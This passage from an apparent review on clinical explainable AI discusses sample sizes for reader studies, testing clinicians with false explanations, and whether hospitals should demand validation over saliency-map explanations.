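Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies without and with the explanation. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 70% to 75%, a study needs

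7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 readings per arm

Barnett and colleagues had 800 readings with the AI and 800 without it. That was plenty to detect a 24-point gain, but by this formula it would not have been enough to detect a 5-point gain from adding prototypes to a prediction.

Readings by the same person aren't independent, because a skilled reader tends to be right on many cases. If each person reads m cases and the correlation between their results is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many readings. With 50 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the 1,250 readings become about 4,300, or 86 readers per arm.

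A study needs fewer readers if each one works both with and without the explanation, because each reader then serves as their own comparison. The researchers have to vary the order and leave enough time between sessions for readers to forget the cases. Their analysis also has to account for repeated readings of the same case, because 20 readers misled by one confusing ECG are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

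A small study can reveal little about whether a saliency map helps clinicians beyond the AI's prediction, as an example from brain imaging shows. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans in three stages. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last increase was about seven of 875 readings and was not statistically significant. Confirming such a small gain with separate groups would take about 26,000 independent readings per arm. The gain could also come partly from looking at the scan again.

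That review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a larger experiment with the right kind of control, in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments. One group saw an AI diagnosis without an explanation, a second saw the five most likely diagnoses, a third saw the reasoning behind the diagnosis, and a control group worked without AI. With about 500 assessments per group, a study can detect a difference of about 8 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 70%. This estimate does not account for the same radiologists and cases appearing in multiple assessments.

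Measuring what happens when the model is wrong is harder still. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, only 125 of 1,250 readings involve an error. With 125 such readings per arm, a study could reliably detect a fall from 60% to about 43%, but not from 60% to 55%. Detecting the smaller fall would take about 1,500 readings of errors per arm, or 15,000 readings per arm if 10% of the cases shown were errors.

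Researchers can save effort by including extra cases that the model gets wrong, reporting results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and then weighting those results to match the model's real error rate. However, clinicians who often see errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A study could test for this by showing some clinicians errors at the model's real rate.

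### Testing the content of an explanation

Clinicians might trust a prediction more just because something technical appears beside it. A study can test this by keeping the prediction the same but showing a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and then an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with one that assigned the wrong contributions to the patient's features. They compared how correct and faulty explanations affected the accuracy of the doses and the clinicians' confidence.

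Ten cases are too few to measure a small effect, but testing readers with false explanations would work well for recordings. A researcher could move the highlight on an ECG to another beat, or show the similarity ranking from a different window, without changing the prediction. If readers are just as accurate and confident with the false version, they aren't using the content of the explanation. If accuracy falls only with the false version, they are using it, so the explanation has to be faithful to be safe.

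Studies also need to let readers act on their doubts, for example by asking a colleague or ordering another test. A study that forces a choice between two diagnoses can't show whether an explanation led to either step. Recording these steps would show whether a doubtful explanation prompts a useful precaution, and how often it prompts an unnecessary one.

### Should hospitals ask for validation instead?

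Given this evidence, a hospital might do better to ask for proof of a model's performance than for an explanation of how it works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They object specifically to using explanations to justify decisions about individual patients.

Ghassemi and colleagues argue that a heat map shows which part of the input was important to a model's output, but not what about that part was important. Clinicians have to fill this in themselves, and they naturally assume that the model relied on what they would have relied on. The methods are also approximations that can fail for a particular patient, and clinicians cannot tell from the map when this has happened, so it can give them false reassurance. The paper concludes that developers should test models thoroughly,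 both on new patients from the same hospital and at other hospitals, and that regulators should not make explanations a condition of use.

Recent work on ECGs supports doubts about attribution methods. In *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) discuss a study by Arends and colleagues that examined 12 of these methods and more than 1.5 million maps, and found their reliability limited. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that technical reliability would not be enough, because an explanation also has to support clinical decisions.

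*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients that shows how persuasive direct validation can be. A program used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death, and in the intervention group it sent the doctor a report and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients whose ECGs the program had classified as high risk.

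The trial tested the whole process, including how doctors responded, which can't be predicted from accuracy on stored ECGs. No reader study of explanations offers evidence of the same quality. But the trial compared warnings with no warnings, so it can't show whether adding an explanation would have made the warnings more or less effective.

One good reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that explanations can reveal faults that validation misses. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. Such a model could pass a test at any hospital where priests visit dying patients, then fail when visiting patterns change. This is a strong argument for examining a model before use, but Ghassemi and colleagues also accept explanations as a tool for developers and auditors. The disagreement is mainly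 about showing explanations to clinicians at the bedside.

Built-in explanations are still open to the objection about missing meaning, because neither a window's contribution nor a matching prototype shows what the network found in the signal. Their supporters can reply that the objection about unreliable methods doesn't apply, because these explanations are not approximations.

The most important reply is that a clinician has to decide about one patient, and validation describes only a group. An explanation could help by pointing the clinician to a stretch of signal that is plainly artefact. The X-ray experiment suggests that clinicians often miss such warnings, but they had to work out what it meant when a heat map highlighted an irrelevant region. Checking a marked EEG window for a loose electrode is a more familiar task, and clinicians might do it better.

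A confidence score can also warn that a prediction for an individual patient may be wrong, and it takes much less time to read than an explanation. Hospitals could test whether low-confidence predictions are wrong more often, and ask clinicians to review those cases without the model's answer. The fairest control for a prediction with an explanation is therefore a prediction with a well-calibrated confidence score. The prototype study had no such control group, and the sleep study presented confidence scores and explanations together, so neither shows whether an explanation is worth the extra reading time.
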